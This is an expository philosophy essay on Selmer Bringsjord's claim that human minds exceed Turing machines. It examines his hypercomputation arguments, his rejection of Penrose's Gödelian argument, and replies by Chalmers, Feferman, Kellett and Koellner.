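# Selmer Bringsjord's case that human minds exceed Turing machines

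## What Bringsjord claims about minds and computers

Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, holds that human beings process information in ways no ordinary computer can, regardless of its speed or memory. *Superminds* (Bringsjord and Zenzen, 2003) was the first book-length defence of this view, and he has since defended it in papers and interviews. He opposes computationalism, the view that minds are information processors no more powerful than a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. He is an unusual critic of computationalism because he runs an AI laboratory and thinks that the best-known argument on his own side, which the physicist Roger Penrose drew from Gödel's theorem, fails.

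### Turing machines and what they cannot compute

Alan Turing described his machine in 1936. It has a tape of squares, as long as the work requires, and a head that reads one square at a time. At each step, the machine's current state and the symbol under the head determine, through a finite table of rules, which symbol it writes, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. When no rule applies, the machine halts, and the contents of the tape are its output. In *Hypercomputation*, a survey of machines more powerful than Turing's, Ord recounts that the rival definitions of computation from the 1930s proved to define the same set of computable functions. Extra tapes and other additions did not expand what the machine could compute. A Turing machine can compute anything a modern computer can.

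Turing machines still cannot compute most functions. Each Turing machine is a finite table, so one could put all of them in a single numbered list, but there are too many functions from natural numbers to natural numbers for any such list. Turing also identified a specific problem that no machine can solve, the halting problem, which is to decide for any program and input whether the program ever stops. If some machine H could solve it, one could build a second machine that takes the description of any machine, uses H to find out whether that machine halts when run on its own description, and does the opposite. When run on its own description, the second machine would halt if and only if it did not halt, so H cannot exist. The proof rules out a single machine that is right in every case, but a machine can still be right about many particular programs. This difference matters a great deal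 for Bringsjord's arguments.

The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever anyone can calculate by a mechanical step-by-step procedure. *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* (2025) describes the philosopher Jack Copeland's argument that the thesis concerns only what humans can compute by rule and leaves open what a machine might compute, although people often take it to cover any possible machine. The thesis also leaves open most of what minds can do, though people often take it to settle that question too. Ord describes the Turing-computable functions as those a mathematician could apparently compute without insight, so getting from the thesis to computationalism requires the further claim that everything a mind does is work of that kind.

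In 1931, Kurt Gödel proved two incompleteness theorems about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of proof that a machine could check. The first is that any consistent system with enough arithmetic has a sentence it can neither prove nor refute. Gödel's example amounts to the sentence G, "G is unprovable in this system". If the system proves only truths, G cannot be false, because a false G would be provable and therefore true. So G is true but has no proof in the system. The second theorem is that no such system can prove its own consistency. Penrose and others have inferred that people see truths no machine can reach. Bringsjord called Penrose's use of Gödel "all messed up" in *Hypercomputation*, a November 2024 interview on the Multiverses podcast.

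### A machine above the Turing limit

In *General Intelligence and Hypercomputation*, Bringsjord (2009) defines hypercomputation using two sets of functions. F contains all functions that take one or more natural numbers and return a natural number, and T contains the functions in F that Turing machines can compute. Hypercomputers compute functions in F that are outside T, and Bringsjord calls the boundary of T the Turing limit.

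The easiest example to picture is the accelerating machine, or Zeus machine. It has the same tape and kind of rule table as a Turing machine, but its first step takes one second, its second half a second, its third a quarter, and so on. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, it completes infinitely many steps in two seconds. To solve the halting problem, it writes 0 on a reserved square, then imitates the program step by step, and changes the 0 to 1 if the program stops. After two seconds, the square holds 1 if the program stops and 0 if it never does. An ordinary machine can follow the same instructions, but its user would have to wait forever before trusting the 0. Nobody has built an accelerating machine, and a head that covered the same distance at every step would soon have to move faster than light.

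Bringsjord insists that efficiency has no bearing on which functions a device can compute. Standard quantum computers, for example, do some tasks much faster than other machines but still compute only functions in T. The accelerating machine's extra power comes not from speed in the everyday sense but from completing an infinite number of steps.

### The three layers of a supermind

In Bringsjord and Zenzen's theory, human persons are superminds. A supermind computes as a Turing machine does, and it also hypercomputes, working at the level of devices that mathematicians have specified but no engineer has built, or perhaps ever can. It also has properties that no machine has on either side of the Turing limit. Christian Posthoff, who reviewed *Superminds. People harness hypercomputation, and more* (2003) for Zentralblatt MATH, identifies the main one as a form of consciousness that is not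 reducible to any sort of information processing.

The middle layer, hypercomputation, is the contested one. Almost everyone grants that people can follow rules, and many philosophers with no interest in hypercomputation doubt that computing could amount to consciousness. Bringsjord has argued for the middle layer from reasoning with infinitely long formulas, from what is logically possible, and from a fast-growing function called the busy beaver. In the Multiverses interview, he said the hypercomputing happens in unconscious processing, which he believes occurs when people tax their minds enough. Introspection therefore can't confirm or refute his claim.

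In *Superminds*, Bringsjord also argues that Turing-level computation is reversible and cognition is not. He still counts this argument among his main attacks on the slogan that cognition is computation. Its mathematical basis is that for every Turing machine there is a reversible one that computes the same function. But an ordinary machine that overwrites its tape loses information, so irreversible processes can also compute Turing-computable functions. In *How minds can be computational systems*, William Rapaport (1998) says computationalism should be understood as the thesis that cognition is computable, meaning that some algorithm would produce the same outputs from the same inputs. That thesis could be true even if brains worked in some quite different way. If thinking is irreversible, that bears on how people think but does not refute the thesis.

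### Strong AI, weak AI and finite lives

Bringsjord rejects strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind, but he practises weak AI, which holds only that computers can simulate what minds do. The last chapter of *Superminds* gives eight prescriptions for practical work in AI and cognitive science. Posthoff found some of the book's other arguments too passionate and thought this chapter the easiest to accept.

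To reject strong AI, Bringsjord needs only the claim that consciousness is more than information processing. If that is true, a program could do everything a person does and still have no mind. He illustrates this with John Searle's Chinese room, a 1980 thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for handling Chinese symbols. His replies convince the people outside that he knows Chinese, though he understands none of them. According to Mind Matters' *How Studying AI Helped a Prof See Why the Mind is Non-Physical* (2025), Bringsjord thinks the same point applies equally to large language models.

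Weak AI is harder to reconcile with the claim that people hypercompute. If people compute some function that no Turing machine computes, no program can match them on every input. Bringsjord responds by limiting the time. He told Multiverses that AIs will be indistinguishable from human persons over finite intervals, except to expert examiners, a position he dates to about 1992. This is mathematically possible because a finite stretch of behaviour is a finite list of inputs and outputs, which a program can reproduce from a lookup table.

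The two positions are consistent, but together they limit the evidence Bringsjord can use. If some Turing machine matches everything a person will ever say or do, then no record of human behaviour, however long, can show that the person was hypercomputing. Bringsjord has to rely on claims about what people could do in principle, given unlimited time, or about what goes on inside them. His best arguments are of this kind, so it is strange that he sometimes also appeals to what AI has so far failed to do.

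### Interesting stories and the Church-Turing thesis

Bringsjord and Zenzen count the Church-Turing thesis as a core part of computationalism, and they try to refute it with an example from literature. Readers can tell whether a story is interesting. Bringsjord and Zenzen argue that this judgment is an effective procedure in the informal sense, yet the set of interesting stories lies above the Turing limit, so no Turing machine can make the judgment for every story. If both premises are true, the thesis is false. The first premise is very doubtful. Turing had in mind a clerk slavishly following simple, explicit instructions, and a reader's response to a story looks like the sort of thing he meant to exclude. Someone can accept that no Turing machine can match a reader's judgment and still deny that the judgment is a mechanical procedure. In that case the example doesn't refute the Church-Turing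 thesis but becomes a direct argument against computationalism, which depends entirely on the premise that the set of interesting stories lies above the Turing limit.

### From hypercomputing to dualism

*Superminds* leaves open what kind of thing a supermind is. It may be a physical thing with non-physical properties, which is property dualism, or it may be a non-physical thing, which is substance dualism. Bringsjord himself is a substance dualist, and one of his reasons runs through hypercomputation:

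1. If human persons are physical, they are their brains, perhaps together with the rest of the central nervous system.
2. Brains are information processors no more powerful than Turing machines.
3. Human persons hypercompute.
4. Therefore human persons are not physical.

The argument is valid. Bringsjord presents it as strong enough to make substance dualism a rational position today, and relies on his other work for the full defence of premise 3. Premises 2 and 3 are hard to hold together, however. As he observes, most AI researchers accept premise 2, but they also believe that brains do the thinking. Anyone he persuades that persons hypercompute loses much of the reason for thinking that brains do not. He has also said things that weaken premise 2. He told Multiverses that if the brain makes any serious use of the real numbers, then "it's definitely hypercomputing", and added that this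 was not an insane view. In the same conversation he listed dualism as one option, alongside the unknown physical effects in the brain that Penrose looks for.

Others who take hypercomputation seriously treat it as a physical process. In *Some Thoughts on Hypercomputation*, Syropoulos (2008) argues that only physical law can limit what intelligence achieves and that hypercomputation seems feasible in our universe. His leading example is Tien Kieu's proposal to use slowly changing quantum systems to decide whether polynomial equations have whole-number solutions, a problem as hard as the halting problem. Warren Smith published what he took to be a refutation, and Kieu replied that the objections were fallacious. Syropoulos also relies on the trial-and-error machines that Hilary Putnam and Mark Gold described in 1965. Such a machine tackles the halting problem by printing "no", running the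 program, and printing "yes" if the program stops. Its last answer is always right. A laptop could do this, but the user never learns whether a "no" is final, so calling the problem solved is a stretch.

Syropoulos's argument is even weaker when he treats Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem as the solution of a non-computable problem. Fermat's theorem is a single statement, and a machine that generated every formal proof would eventually reach a proof of it. His general point still stands, though, that physics determines what physical systems can do, not the definition of a Turing machine. Ord agrees, and thinks the failure to design a hypercomputer so far is poor evidence that one is impossible. If either is right, premise 2 needs an argument from physics, and the consensus in AI does not provide one.

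### The invitation to AI researchers

In a two-page paper for a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, Bringsjord argues that people reason about functions beyond the Turing limit using formal schemes that no Turing-level language can directly represent. He predicts that most AI researchers will expect to translate these schemes into standard form without losing meaning. He invites those who want to build general intelligence to look for new formalisms instead.

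He cites both abstract and empirical evidence that people hypercompute. The abstract evidence is in his other papers. The empirical evidence is that machines had not yet disproved Descartes's prediction that they would never use language as people do or handle all the events of life as people can by using reason. Machines have improved greatly at both since 2009. Even if they kept falling short, that would be weak evidence, since it could just as well mean that nobody had yet found the right program.

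Bringsjord raises a more interesting question in the paper, a version of which he once put to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI. If minds can compute only the tiny fraction of functions that Turing machines can, how do they explore the enormous space of functions outside it? This does sound odd, but proving something about a function is different from computing its values. The proof that no machine solves the halting problem takes only a few steps, and a computer can check it, even though the halting function is uncomputable. Bringsjord thinks the finite symbols in such a proof carry an infinite content for people that they lack for machines, but that is a separate claim and needs its own argument.

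### Rapaport's reply

Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, has debated these questions with Bringsjord for years and drafted the "yes" side of a planned book in which Bringsjord argues "no". In *Will AI Succeed?*, Rapaport (2022) argues that computability is a mathematical notion, so only a mathematical or logical argument could prove that cognition is not computable, and failing to write the program would not prove it. The proof would have to derive a contradiction from the assumption that some essential aspect of cognition is computable, as Turing did for the halting problem. Many have tried, but no attempt has won general acceptance, with the possible exception of conscious experience. Rapaport concludes that there is no known logical reason to think AI will not succeed. He adds that AI has to reproduce only the results of human mathematical intuition, and may get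 them by other means.

This reply concerns the burden of proof, and its force is limited because an argument can be sound before most people accept it. Rapaport also holds that "cognition" is too vague for anyone to prove it non-computable until someone makes a part of it precise. If so, we would expect no accepted proof whether or not computationalism is true, and the lack of one is little evidence either way. Martin Davis, a logician and a leading critic of the whole field, makes a weaker claim. He writes in *The Myth of Hypercomputation* that executing algorithms is surely one of the things brains do, that nobody knows whether it is all they do, and that Ockham's razor favours supposing that it is. Rapaport's demand is still useful because it specifies that Bringsjord must produce a precisely defined function that Turing machines cannot compute and a reason to believe that people can compute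 it.

Bringsjord complains that AI researchers never set a date for matching the human mind. He told Multiverses that they have been promising to do it "tomorrow" for as long as he has been in the field, and that he finds no basis for their confidence except the assumption that thought is Turing-level computation. In the same interview he offered working programmers as evidence that minds exceed Turing machines. No Turing machine can decide, for two arbitrary programs, whether they compute the same function, yet good software developers face such questions all the time, and he doesn't believe that their success is just luck. But developers don't need luck to succeed, because they work with particular programs, mostly ones written to be understood, and they still make mistakes. A Turing machine can also succeed on a restricted class of programs, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think that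 people succeed on all programs.

Some AI researchers have since taken up the kind of work that Bringsjord invited in 2009. In *Infinite Time Turing Machines and their Applications*, Weerawarana and Braun (2025) argue that current AI models struggle with problems that call for infinite processes because the models are built on finite computation. They propose a new computing architecture, inspired by the mathematics of machines that run through infinitely many steps, as a route to human-level AI. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) makes the opposite assumption to Bringsjord's about human minds, treating them as Turing-universal, able with unlimited resources to carry out any computation a Turing machine can, and no more.

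Bringsjord has also been arguing for dualism with an argument that does not mention the Turing limit. According to Mind Matters, he argues that people understand things such as triangles in general or an algorithm, that these objects and the understanding of them are non-physical, and that whoever understands them must therefore be non-physical too. In an interview transcript from Mind Matters (2024), he acknowledged that the last step needs defending, since some philosophers, including the late Dale Jacquette, accept non-physical thinking without non-physical thinkers. He has not given up the older argument, however. On his web page in 2026, he still recommends his 2004 paper "The Modal Argument for Hypercomputing Minds" as a technical warm-up for a forthcoming book on whether AI will match human intelligence, apparently the debate with Rapaport under a new title.

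## Why Bringsjord rejects Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

Bringsjord agrees with Penrose that human minds exceed Turing machines, but thinks Penrose's argument for this is fallacious. The philosopher J. R. Lucas published the first well-known version of the argument in 1961. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Penrose revived it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), adding claims about consciousness and quantum physics.

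Bringsjord also has a professional stake in whether Penrose's argument works, because he practises weak AI. If the argument works, no computer can even simulate what a mathematician does, so it counts against weak AI as well as strong AI. Bringsjord and Zenzen's chapter on Penrose in *Superminds* has a section titled "Why Weak AI is Invulnerable".

### The core argument of *Shadows of the Mind*

Penrose starts with a numbered list of all the computations that take one natural number as input: C₀, C₁, C₂ and so on. C_q(n) is the qth computation run on the number n. He then supposes that A is a procedure for finding out that computations never stop. A takes two numbers, q and n, and it stops only when it has established that C_q(n) runs forever. A may fail to stop in some cases where C_q(n) does run forever, but it must be sound, so it never stops in error. The argument then runs as follows:

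1. If A(q, n) stops, then C_q(n) never stops.
2. Let q be the same number as n. If A(n, n) stops, then C_n(n) never stops.
3. A(n, n) depends on only one number, so it must be somewhere in the list. Call it C_k, so that A(n, n) = C_k(n).
4. Let n be k. Then A(k, k) = C_k(k).
5. By step 2, if A(k, k) stops, then C_k(k) never stops.
6. By steps 4 and 5, if C_k(k) stops, then it never stops. So it never stops, and neither does A(k, k).

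These steps concern only machines. Penrose then makes a claim about people, which is that if we know A is sound, we know that C_k(k) never stops, even though A cannot establish this. He concludes that A fails to capture our understanding. He applies this argument to an A that contains every method mathematicians have for showing that a computation never stops.

The argument works against simple procedures. Suppose A simulates a computation and stops if the machine ever repeats an earlier combination of state, tape contents and head position, since it must then be looping. Anyone can see that this A is sound, so anyone who follows the six steps knows of a computation that runs forever without A detecting it. The question is whether the same reasoning works when A is as complicated as a mathematician.

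### A missing step and how to repair it

Bringsjord and Xiao (2000), in *A refutation of Penrose's Gödelian case against artificial intelligence*, tried to write the argument out in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not". Bringsjord and Zenzen reworked the paper as the second chapter of *Superminds*. Steps 1 and 2 hold in the formal version, but step 3 does not, because A starts with two numbers on its tape, separated by a punctuation mark, while every machine in Penrose's list starts with one. A is therefore not identical to any C_k, even when its two inputs are equal.

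Bringsjord and Zenzen saw that a close substitute for A is easy to build. A new machine can take n, copy it to make the pair (n, n), and then imitate A step by step. They called two machines related in this way "approximately identical" and proposed a lemma to fill the gap in the argument. Suppose that if a machine M_n halts on the pair (n, n), then it never halts on n alone. According to the lemma, some machine M_q that is approximately identical to M_n then never halts on its own number q.

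In *A Multi-Faceted Attack on the Busy Beaver Problem*, a master's thesis that Bringsjord supervised, Kellett (2005) agreed that Penrose's step 3 was flawed but thought it unfair to Penrose to repair the step with this lemma. The lemma starts from a machine running on its own number. Kellett argued that using it to reach Penrose's conclusion would require k to be the number of A itself, which Penrose does not need.

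The lemma, as Kellett reproduces it, is also false. One counterexample is a machine that searches its tape for the punctuation mark, halts if it finds one, and otherwise runs forever. It halts on (n, n) but never on n, so it satisfies the condition. But any approximately identical machine behaves as this one does on a pair, so it halts on every number, including its own.

Kellett's simpler replacement is that for every machine that takes two numbers, there is a machine that takes one number n, halts exactly when the first halts on (n, n), and leaves the same output. This is true because a machine can copy n and then run the first machine on the pair. It is also all that Penrose needs, since the remaining steps still follow if "A(n, n) is C_k(n)" is replaced with "A(n, n) behaves as C_k(n) does". The formal gap is real, but it is a slip in presentation and not a reason to reject the argument.

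### Three charges of fallacy

Bringsjord and Xiao's case against Penrose goes beyond that gap. In the abstract of the preprint, which Bringsjord posted in February 2000, they wrote that "over and above these defects" Penrose's argument is at best an instance of one of three fallacies. The first is denying the antecedent, which means reasoning from "if P then Q" and "not P" to "not Q". The second is begging the question, or assuming what one sets out to prove. The third is equivocation, or changing a word's meaning between steps. They offered these as alternatives, so Penrose would have to show that his argument commits none of them.

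Of the three, begging the question applies most clearly to the argument as Penrose gives it. His last step requires mathematicians to know that A is sound. If A contains all of their methods for showing that computations never stop, this is a very strong assumption about what those methods can achieve. Someone who believes that mathematicians are Turing machines has no reason to grant it. Kellett's defence shows exactly where the assumption comes in, because he writes out the part of the argument about people as well as the part about machines.

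### Kellett's proof and the soundness of A

Kellett introduces a symbol, ψ(q, n), for the claim that mathematicians have some method of showing that C_q(n) never stops. He then supposes, in order to derive a contradiction, that some machine A has two properties:

- If A(q, n) stops, then C_q(n) never stops. (A is sound.)
- If ψ(q, n), then A(q, n) stops. (A captures every human method.)

By his lemma, there is a one-input machine C_c that behaves on each n as A does on (n, n). The familiar reasoning shows that C_c(c) never stops. Kellett argues that this follows by simple logic, which mathematicians can use, so ψ(c, c) is true. By the second property, A(c, c) must then stop. But A(c, c) behaves as C_c(c) does, so it never stops. Kellett concludes that no such A exists, and he takes this as evidence that people hypercompute when they judge that a machine will never halt.

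The mistake is in the step to ψ(c, c), which Kellett justifies in a footnote. He has shown only that C_c(c) never stops *if A is sound*, and at that point in the proof the soundness of A is a supposition. A claim can follow from a supposition without mathematicians being able to establish it. For example, if we suppose that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, it follows that the number is even, but not that any astronomer can show it.

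To fill the gap, Kellett would need to add the premise that mathematicians can establish that A is sound. With that premise the proof works, but it rules out a sound machine that captures every human method only if mathematicians can show that the machine is sound. If mathematicians were equivalent to a sound machine whose soundness no one could establish, C_c(c) would run forever, A would never stop on (c, c), and no mathematician would be able to prove that C_c(c) runs forever either. They could prove only that if A is sound, C_c(c) runs forever, and a machine can prove that too.

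David Chalmers and Solomon Feferman had identified this condition a decade earlier, in reviews of *Shadows* for the journal *Psyche*. Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, restated Penrose's halting result as a theorem with the correctness of A among its hypotheses. The theorem holds in that form, but it does not establish that any particular A is correct. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, considered what would follow if a sound formal system F captured our reasoning. F could prove that if F is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true, but it could not prove that F is consistent. We should therefore expect to see that the conditional is true but not that F is consistent, which is unsurprising given that F might be as complex as a brain. Chalmers accepted that Penrose had ruled out a "knowably sound" system, but said that this was no threat to AI.

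Penrose argued that we could recognise F as sound because, if F captures our reasoning, we can see that its axioms are true, and we would not rely on rules of inference that we found fundamentally dubious. Chalmers replied that F need not be a list of axioms and rules. It could be a simulation of a whole brain that takes in a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no". A theorem by the logician William Craig can be used to convert such a system into axioms and rules, but the rules may be about as complicated as the original program, and we could not check them by inspection.

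Learning from brain science which system we are would not help either. That would require perception, which brings in information from outside F, and we could be F and still learn from outside information that F is consistent. A contradiction arises only if F's consistency can be derived within F.

Feferman also found technical errors in *Shadows*, mainly about a condition called omega-consistency, which is stronger than ordinary consistency. Penrose (1996) accepted the corrections and changed later printings, but said they did not affect his essential arguments. Bringsjord and Zenzen similarly thought that the complaints about Penrose's scholarship did not refute his core argument, which they believed had other faults.

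### Penrose's new argument

In his reply to nine commentators in *Psyche*, Penrose complained that only Chalmers had discussed what he considered the central new argument of the book. It avoids the need to inspect F and find it sound. Let "I am F" be shorthand for "F contains all the methods of mathematical proof that are humanly accessible". A mathematician presented with F reasons like this:

1. If I am F, then F is sound, because my methods of proof are sound.
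2. In that case F′ is sound as well, where F′ is F with the assumption "I am F" added, since adding a truth to a sound system leaves it sound.
3. So if I am F, the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just derived that sentence from the assumption that I am F, which is exactly the sort of reasoning F′ is supposed to contain.
5. So I am not F.

Bringsjord and Xiao dismissed the *Psyche* version as another failure and as the "same confused refrain" that Lucas had begun. Chalmers, however, thought the argument free of the obvious flaws in Lucas's version and in Penrose's earlier ones, and said he saw no knockdown refutation. His assessment is fairer, because the new argument doesn't use the premise that defeated the old one. It derives the soundness of F from the supposition "I am F" and the mathematician's confidence in mathematics.

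Chalmers then argued that this confidence is the problem. Following a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, another commentator, he considered a system that can do ordinary arithmetic and reason about its own beliefs. He assumed that whenever the system can assert something with certainty, it can also assert that it believes it, and that the system knows this about itself. He also assumed that the system asserts its own consistency and knows it can draw simple logical consequences.

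Gödel's method lets us construct a sentence G that is equivalent to "I do not believe G". The system can work out that if it believed G, it would also believe that it did not believe G, and so would believe a contradiction. It is certain that it believes no contradictions, so it concludes that it does not believe G. But this conclusion is equivalent to G, so the system asserts G and therefore believes it, which makes the system inconsistent.

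This reasoning doesn't depend on the system being a computer. Any mind, whatever its powers, would meet the same contradiction, so Penrose can't use it to show that minds are not computers. Chalmers concluded that we may well be sound but cannot know it with complete certainty.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz draws a similar warning from the Knower paradox, which uses knowledge in place of belief. In this paradox, G amounts to "I do not know G". If I knew G, it would be true, so I would not know it. Therefore I do not know G, and I have apparently proved it, which should mean that I know it. The paradox does not assume that a machine could list everything I know. Schwarz says the easiest solution is to deny that I can come to know G by going through its proof. In that case, we should be wary of arguments that rely on our ability to come to know other Gödel sentences this way.

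### Penrose's restriction and Yablo's paradox

Penrose replied to Chalmers that the contradiction arises only if the system can make assertions of every kind. His own argument concerned P-sentences, each of which states that a particular Turing machine computation never halts. He imagined a system that asserts a P-sentence if and only if it is true and makes no other kind of assertion. Such a system can privately believe that all its assertions are true without inconsistency. Chalmers's sentence G causes no contradiction because, for this system, G is not a P-sentence. The system is not a computer, so if trusting one's own assertions leads to contradiction only for computers, Penrose can still attribute the contradiction to the assumption that we are computers.

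This reply shows that self-trust can be harmless, but Penrose's argument needs more than trust in P-sentences. The mathematician has to trust reasoning of the form "if I am F, then this computation never halts". "I am F" is a claim about all humanly accessible proof, so it isn't a P-sentence, and neither is the conditional. A computationalist can also accept that mathematicians trust each proof they check, but deny that they can prove in general that their methods never lead to false conclusions. Similarly, all the theorems of the standard axioms for arithmetic are true, but one cannot derive this from the axioms.

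Bringsjord and Zenzen brought another paradox into the dispute, which the philosopher Stephen Yablo published in 1993. It concerns an endless list of sentences, S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on, each stating that all the later ones are untrue. If one of them, say S₅, is true, then S₆ and everything after it are untrue. But S₆ is then also true, because everything after it is untrue, and this is a contradiction. The same reasoning applies to any sentence in the list, so none of them is true. But then all the sentences after S₁ are untrue, which makes S₁ true. Every step looks like one a mathematician would accept, and no sentence in the list refers to itself.

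Yablo's paradox is awkward for anyone who says that mathematicians' most secure reasoning is free of contradiction. In conversation with Bringsjord and Zenzen, Penrose seemed inclined to object that the paradox appears to go beyond standard set theory. They found this odd, because *Shadows* is full of reasoning that seems to go beyond first-order logic, including a proof about hexagonal numbers that relies on a diagram. Penrose's restriction to P-sentences is a better defence. Yablo's sentences are about one another's truth, not about whether computations halt, so the paradox does not show that mathematicians contradict themselves about halting. But it does show that reasoning can seem unassailable and still go wrong, which is a reason to doubt that we can know with certainty that our methods of proof are sound.

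### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel himself concluded more cautiously from his theorems that either no machine can match the mind's power to prove mathematical truths, or there are absolutely undecidable sentences, which no humanly possible proof could settle. The reason is the same one that defeats Kellett's proof. If some sound machine captures everything people can prove, then its Gödel sentence is true but no person can ever prove it, and no one can disprove it because it is true. Both alternatives may be true, so Lucas and Penrose could argue directly for the first without ruling out the second.

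Philosophers have since asked whether any precise version of Penrose's new argument establishes the first half. In *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, Stern proved that no consistent theory of truth and absolute provability allows a straightforward formalisation of the argument. Stern did find a reasonable theory in which Penrose's overall strategy leads to a sound argument, but judged that argument implausible because it relies on a pathological feature, so it gives little support to the view that minds exceed machines.

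The most complete study is a pair of papers by the philosopher Peter Koellner. Koellner (2018) examines the early arguments for the first half of the disjunction, and *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* examines Penrose's new one. The new argument needs notions of truth and absolute provability that apply to sentences containing those notions. Unrestricted use of such notions leads to paradox, so Koellner constructed a formal system, DTK, with rules for handling them safely. Gödel's disjunction is provable in DTK, but Penrose's argument is invalid there. Koellner also proved that neither half of the disjunction can be proved or refuted in DTK or in certain stronger versions of it.

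A defender of Penrose could still propose different principles about truth and provability, as Stern's results illustrate. But the argument would then depend on those principles, which would need their own defence. The simpler argument is also still disputed. LSE's *New article godel and the nature of the mind* (2024) describes an article in which the logician Wesley Wrigley argues that Gödel's theorems do not imply that the mind is non-computational.

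Koellner showed that within DTK, nobody can prove or refute the claim that the mind exceeds every machine. Bringsjord can therefore consistently reject Penrose's argument and keep its conclusion, provided he has some other reason to believe it.

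## Two arguments from infinity: infinitary logic and the modal argument

Bringsjord also gives two arguments that do not require mathematicians to know that their own methods are sound. He argues first that logicians reason with infinitely long formulas, which no Turing machine can do, and second that it is possible for a person to complete infinitely many steps of a calculation.

### Infinitely long formulas

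First-order logic allows only finite formulas, and this limits what it can express. Even the set of all first-order truths about the natural numbers does not rule out numbers other than 0, 1, 2 and so on. Suppose we add a new name, c, to those truths, along with the sentences "c is not 0", "c is not 1", "c is not 2" and so on forever. Any finite part of this collection can be true, because it excludes only finitely many numbers and c can name one of the rest. By the compactness theorem, a basic result about first-order logic, the whole collection can then be true at once. So the first-order truths also hold in a structure with an extra "number" that comes after every natural number.

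The logic L(ω₁,ω) lets "and" and "or" join infinitely many formulas, as long as one could number them first, second, third and so on. Each string of quantifiers ("for all x", "for some y") must still be finite. In this logic, "every x is 0, or 1, or 2, or 3, …" is a single formula, and it rules out the extra number. The logic also has infinite proofs. For example, one may infer from the infinitely many premises "0 is P", "1 is P", "2 is P" and so on that all of them hold.

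Bringsjord and Zenzen turned this logic against computationalism in the third chapter of *Superminds*. Syropoulos sets out their argument in *Hyperminds*, a chapter of his 2008 book on hypercomputation:

1. Suppose that all reasoning is computable.
2. Then every case of reasoning is some computation by a Turing machine.
3. Every computation by a Turing machine has an equivalent deduction in first-order logic.
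4. So every case of reasoning is some deduction in first-order logic.
5. Reasoning with L(ω₁,ω) is not any deduction in first-order logic.
6. So not all reasoning is computable.

An obvious reply is that nobody has ever written down an infinitely long formula. Bringsjord and Zenzen's own example is

⋁ₙ ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ ∀y (y = x₁ ∨ … ∨ y = xₙ)

The large ⋁ stands for an infinite "or", and the formula means that there is at most one thing, or at most two, and so on, so there are only finitely many things. First-order logic can't express this, but the infinitary formula fits on one line. A program can store it as a rule that produces the nth part for any n, and can check a proof that uses it by checking the reasoning for an arbitrary n. Logicians do much the same. Most formulas of L(ω₁,ω) have no finite description, since there are more formulas than finite descriptions, and no logician works with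 one of those individually.

Bringsjord and Zenzen answered this reply by saying that David Hilbert had wanted to base mathematics on the fact that proofs are finite strings on finite sheets of paper, and that Gödel showed this was not enough. In their view, Gödel proved that some proofs about the natural numbers need "some form of infinitistic reasoning". But Gödel's theorem shows only that no single formal system settles every question, not that people have given a proof that no formal system can express. Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 proof that arithmetic is consistent is a standard example of reasoning that goes beyond Hilbert's methods, because it uses induction along an ordering longer than the natural numbers. Standard set theory can still express it as a finite proof, which a program can check.

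The word "equivalent" in step 3 raises another problem, which Syropoulos does not mention. Turing showed how to describe a machine in first-order sentences so that one can deduce each stage of its computation. The deduction encodes the computation, as a written record of moves encodes a game of chess. Reasoning about infinite formulas also has a first-order equivalent of this kind, because logicians prove theorems about L(ω₁,ω) in set theory, which is a first-order theory. Step 5 denies this, so Bringsjord and Zenzen need a stricter standard of equivalence, under which the deduction must have the same content as the infinite formulas themselves. But they have given no reason to accept step 4 under that standard.

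Bringsjord still relies on the example of infinitary logic, which Zencastr's summary of his 2024 interview describes as beyond Turing computation. He could defend the stricter standard with his claim that finite symbols carry infinite content for people but not for machines. But then the logician and the program would differ in what they understand, not in what they can work out. That is Searle's point about the Chinese room, and it would not be evidence of hypercomputation.

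### The modal argument

In *The modal argument for hypercomputing minds*, Bringsjord and Arkoudas (2004) rejected the arguments of Gödel, Lucas and Penrose and offered a new one. It starts from the premise that human minds could be hypercomputers and concludes that "such minds are in fact hypercomputers".

Modal logic is the logic of possibility and necessity. In this argument, the symbol ◇ means "it is logically or mathematically possible that", which is a very weak condition. Travelling faster than light, for example, is logically possible. M₀ is a particular universal Turing machine, meaning one that can run any program, and D(x, M₀, i) means that x determines whether M₀ halts on input i. In Syropoulos's presentation, the argument runs as follows:

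1. For every Turing machine M, there is an input i such that M cannot possibly determine whether M₀ halts on i. In symbols, ∀M ∃i ¬◇D(M, M₀, i).
2. Suppose that every person is a Turing machine.
3. Then for every person P, there is an input i such that P cannot possibly determine whether M₀ halts on i: ∀P ∃i ¬◇D(P, M₀, i).
4. But for every person and every input, it is possible that the person determines whether M₀ halts on that input: ∀P ∀i ◇D(P, M₀, i).
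5. Since there are persons, 3 and 4 contradict each other, so the supposition in 2 is false.

Premise 1 comes from the halting problem. What a rule table does on a given input is a mathematical fact, so a machine that fails on an input could not have succeeded on it. Premise 4 rests on imagining a person who speeds up like the accelerating machine, follows M₀ through infinitely many steps and then reports whether it halted.

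The argument uses a principle about identity to move from what is possible to what is actually true. If Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens, nothing could happen to Twain that could not happen to Clemens. So if one thing could do something that another could not, the two are distinct, even if the first never does it. Bringsjord and Arkoudas therefore don't need to find anyone who has solved the halting problem.

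The principle applies only if "is" in step 2 means identity. But Syropoulos explains step 2 as the claim that persons are physically realised Turing machines, and a physical object that realises one machine could have realised another. A laptop running a chess program could have been running a draughts program, even though the chess program could not have played draughts, because a program that did so would be a different program. This difference doesn't show that the laptop isn't running the chess program. Similarly, a brain might run a program that fails on input i even though the same person, with a different education, would have got i right. Premise 4 requires no more than this, because it concerns one input at a time, and for any single input there is some program that gives the right answer. This objection is not among those Syropoulos reports.

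### Imagining a person who accelerates

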